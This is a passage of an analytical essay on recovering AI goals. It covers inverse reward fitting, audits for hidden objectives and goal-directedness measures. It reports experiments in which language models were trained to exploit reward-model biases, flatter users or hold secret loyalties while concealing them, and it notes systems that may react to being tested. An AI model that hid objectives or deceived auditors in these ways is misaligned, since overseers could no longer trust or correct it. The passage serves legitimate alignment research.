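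The fitting procedure also made the task easier, because each round compared 50 toxic sentences with 50 non-toxic ones and the program only had to learn a distinction the researchers had already drawn. The larger model's behaviour contained little evidence of its reward, since training had only lowered its probability of a toxic output from 23.65% to 22.16% on one set of prompts. Much of the 88.52% accuracy therefore probably came from how the researchers had sorted the sentences.

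Several different rewards fitted about equally well. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a version of the reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. For the smaller model, they show eight versions that classified sentences with similarly high accuracy but assigned different rewards. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Part of this difference may not matter, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how sentences compare. The variety must come from the method, because a single classifier supplied the training reward. The researchers nevertheless consider it a strength, saying that it reflects the variability of human preferences.

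### Better predictions from a worse copy

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, directly measured how far a recovered reward is from the true one. They shift the true and recovered rewards so that each list averages zero, scale each list so that its absolute values add up to 1, and add up the absolute differences between the two lists. The largest possible distance is 2. If the true rewards of three texts are 0, 1 and 2, recovered rewards of 0, 2 and 4 have a distance of 0, because only the scale differs. Recovered rewards of 0, 4 and 5 put the texts in the same order but have a distance of 0.33.

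Patel and colleagues trained four small models to avoid toxic language. For each model, they collected 20,000 pairs of outputs, with one output in each pair from before the training and one from after. They compared an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with versions that give extra weight to "failures", such as pairs that the fitted reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The table shows results for a model with 410 million parameters. F1 is a standard measure of how well the reward classifies outputs, and higher is better.

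| Method | F1 | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on pairs with a small or reversed gap | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Extra weight on failures found with the true toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

The reward with the best F1 was further from the true reward than the ordinary fit was. In Patel and colleagues' figures, the version that came closest to the true reward used the correct labels, which an observer of an unknown goal wouldn't have. They write that their method without labels came closest, but it didn't in their figures.

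They also prove that extra requirements on the failures leave fewer possible rewards, and infer that the recovered reward can't end up further from the true one. That doesn't follow, because the extra requirements may exclude the true reward. For example, if the true reward scores two texts almost equally, a method that requires a clear gap between them will distort it.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimated a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single reward. The distribution started broad and narrowed over five rounds as they added more pairs of outputs. They then retrained the original model using the average reward from a given round. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive, off-topic fragments. With rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text and became about as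 non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward.

Training a new model on a recovered reward is a useful test because the model produces outputs that appeared in none of the comparisons, and rewards that ranked the old outputs the same way may rank these differently. However, more data can narrow the distribution over possible rewards around a wrong answer. This will happen with Bou and colleagues' method if the true reward isn't a weighted sum of fixed features, because the method considers only such sums.

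### Comparing a model with its former self

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, looked at how training changes the probability of each answer. Developers usually train a language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its original behaviour. If training finds the best balance, the difference in reward between answers a and b to the same prompt is

$$r(a)-r(b)=\beta\left[\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(a)}{p_{\text{old}}(a)}-\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(b)}{p_{\text{old}}(b)}\right]$$

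where p is the probability of an answer before or after training, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original behaviour. Suppose β is 1, the probability of a rises from 1% to 2%, and that of b falls from 2% to 1%. The difference in reward is then ln 2 − ln 0.5, or about 1.39. An observer who saw only the trained model and assumed Boltzmann choices with β = 1 would estimate ln 2, or 0.69, because he couldn't know that the model used to favour b.

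Nobody can list the probabilities of all possible answers, so for each prompt Beigi and colleagues take one answer from the trained model and four from the original model, then fit a reward that distinguishes the trained model's answer from the other four. They tested this on a language model with seven billion parameters, which they trained on five existing reward models in turn.

The recovered rewards agreed with the true ones on 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs of answers. The rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. Beigi and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 chose these models' answers over those of the models trained on the true rewards 45.8% to 49.2% of the time. The recovered rewards therefore reproduced most of the behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that different rewards can produce the same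 behaviour, and say they need only a reward that explains how the behaviour changed, not the exact one used in training.

The rank correlation was lowest for ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers on several objectives and weights those objectives according to the prompt. Of the rewards in these studies, it comes closest to a planted set of goals. But the comparison used only its overall score, so it doesn't show whether the method could recover the separate objectives or the rule for weighting them.

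### Looking for a hidden objective

In the tests described above, researchers knew roughly what they were looking for. Marks and colleagues removed this advantage in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal this objective. Teams that had not been told the objective then investigated the model using behavioural tests, tools for examining its internal activity, and analysis of its training data. Several teams identified the objective, relying heavily on samples of the training data, but the team without access to the data did not.

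One team's failure is weak evidence that behaviour can't reveal such an objective, since teams differ in skill and luck. But the result makes sense, because an investigator with access to the training data may find a hypothesis there that she would not have thought of, and can then test it on the model's behaviour. She can rarely tell from a list of choices what to test next.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to 56 models. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour they made four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses at its planted behaviour, and the researchers counted a run as successful if any guess was right.

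The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. It reliably found behaviours that appear in most conversations, such as flattery. More varied behavioural evidence helped most. When a second model wrote many different prompts and collected the answers, the success rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%, depending on the kind of prompt. Tools for examining internal activity helped somewhat with some models, but made little difference or did harm with others. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could turn up relevant evidence without helping, because the agent used the tool too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis.

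Results depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. On models that had learned from example conversations, the gains were modest and largely disappeared after the stronger training against confessing. The investigator may therefore have been recovering what the documents said about the model, as well as inferring something from its choices. Success rates for planted behaviours may not hold for goals that a model acquires in other ways.

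These results support using behaviour as evidence, as long as the investigator can choose the situations the model faces. But *AuditBench* tests whether an investigator can discover a disposition, not whether she can identify the goal behind it. If a model flatters people, she succeeds by reporting that it does, without having to find out whether it aims to please them, to earn high ratings, or to make them easier to persuade.

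### Measuring goal-directedness

Another approach is to measure how strongly a system pursues a particular goal. In 2024 MacDermott and colleagues proposed that an agent is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by assuming it optimises that function. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* explains the idea with a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a maze.

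Suppose the mouse passes ten junctions and turns towards the cheese at nine of them. If we assume it turns towards the cheese 90% of the time, this record has a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 3.9%. If we assume it turns at random, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The first assumption makes the record about 40 times as probable. The score is the logarithm of this ratio divided by the number of junctions, which is ln 40 / 10, or about 0.37. A mouse that always turned towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that did so half the time would score 0.

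This score can mislead us when the mouse has several goals. Suppose a cat guards the way to the cheese at five of the ten junctions, and the mouse turns away only at those five. Its score for seeking cheese is 0, although it may want the cheese badly. A utility function that includes both the cheese and the cat predicts all ten turns and gets 0.69, but we have to think of including the cat. And if a bowl of water is always beside the cheese, seeking water and seeking cheese get the same score.

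*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises further problems for behavioural measures. If the maze contains no cheese, or if every route leads to the same place, random wandering is as good as any other strategy, so the mouse's behaviour can't reveal what it wants. A low score may also mean the mouse is incapable rather than uninterested. To address this, Everitt and colleagues have proposed measuring an agent's abilities separately, then comparing its behaviour with the best those abilities allow.

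The granularity of goals is harder to deal with. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger. The paper also considers a maze with two mice that watch each other. If one of them walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. Telling these explanations apart requires assumptions about what each mouse thinks the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. Testing an AI system poses a similar problem if the system may be reacting to the test.

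Some researchers look inside the system instead. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained classifiers on systems whose training they knew. They started with small decision problems that had ten states and four actions. For half of the problems they computed the best policy for some reward, and for the other half they picked a policy at random. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. They measured a policy's goal-directedness by the classifier's odds that it came from a reward, so a probability of 80% gives a score of 0.8/0.2 = 4. One of the most useful clues was whether the policy stayed in the same state, which policies computed from a reward did less often.

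Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned a language model on mathematics problems in two ways, scoring either every token of each text or only one chosen at random. They consider the second method more goal-directed, by analogy with an agent that rarely gets a reward and so has to plan ahead. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity could distinguish the two, even when the models had learned from a different set of problems. But both models had learned to predict the same kind of text, so the classifier detected only how much of the text was scored during training, which can't be used to infer which goal a model has.

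*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects that such classifiers learn from a sample of supposedly goal-directed systems and may not generalise to others. The classifiers also can't easily distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it within an hour. According to the paper, behavioural and internal methods both assume that someone can list the possible goals and specify them precisely.

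This criticism is right that every score depends on the candidate goals the observer has in mind, but that doesn't make all candidates equally good. If we replace the cheese with bread, a mouse that wants any food will still come, but one that wants only cheese won't. An observer who has specified both goals can therefore use the mouse's behaviour to choose between them. The criticism is stronger against anyone who claims to have measured how goal-directed a system is without specifying the goal.

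### Planting several related goals

None of the tests described here involved planting several interrelated goals in one system and then trying to recover the relations among them. Patel and colleagues leave multiple objectives to future work. Bou and colleagues studied toxicity and helpfulness separately, and each model in *AuditBench* has only one planted behaviour. The LEMUR and MOCI experiments involved several known goals, but their purpose was to separate the aims of different teachers or demonstrators.

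The missing experiment could use agents that write reports. As before, report A is accurate but slow, C is fast but inaccurate, B is fairly good at both, and D is faster than C and slightly more accurate. Researchers would train four kinds of agent that all rank B first, A second and C third, but for different reasons. The table shows what each kind should choose when the conditions change.

| Planted goal structure | A or C, ordinary conditions | A or D, ordinary conditions | A or C, user corrects errors | A or C, marked as a draft |
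|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off: values accuracy and speed for their own sake | A | D | A | A |
| Means to an end: values only usable reports | A | D | C | A |
| Priority: puts sufficient accuracy before speed | A | A | A | A |
| Context: trades off as above, but ignores accuracy in drafts | A | D | A | C |

To plant these differences, the researchers would have to train each agent partly in conditions where the four goal structures lead to different choices, because all four lead to the same choices about reports A, B and C in ordinary conditions. For example, the agent that should value only usable reports could practise with readers who don't mind errors. The researchers would also have to hide this part of the training from the investigators.

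Next, the researchers would have to check that each agent had acquired the planted structure by testing it in conditions it wasn't trained on. If the second agent had only learned to ignore accuracy for tolerant readers, it would still choose A when the user corrects errors. It might also choose A because it didn't realise that corrections make C usable. The researchers could rule out this second explanation by having the agent predict how many reports will be usable in each case.

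The investigators would begin with only the choices among A, B and C in ordinary conditions. They should conclude that these choices fit all four structures, so any method that confidently names one is overconfident. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and a method that consistently did better would have to be using some accidental difference between the agents.

In the next stage, the investigators could choose their own conditions. The researchers would tell only some of them the four candidate structures, to show how much depends on having the right hypothesis. They would score each method on whether it identifies the correct relation between the goals and whether it predicts choices in conditions nobody had tried. Other investigators would also get the training data or access to the agents' internal activity, so that the researchers could measure what each adds.

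A classifier that reads internal activity might be detecting traces of a particular training method instead of goal structure, so it needs a further check. The researchers could train it on the report-writing agents, then test it on taxis that pursue safety and punctuality and have the same four goal structures but were trained by different methods. If it could still identify the taxis that value punctuality only as a means, it would have learned something about goal structure that applies beyond one task.
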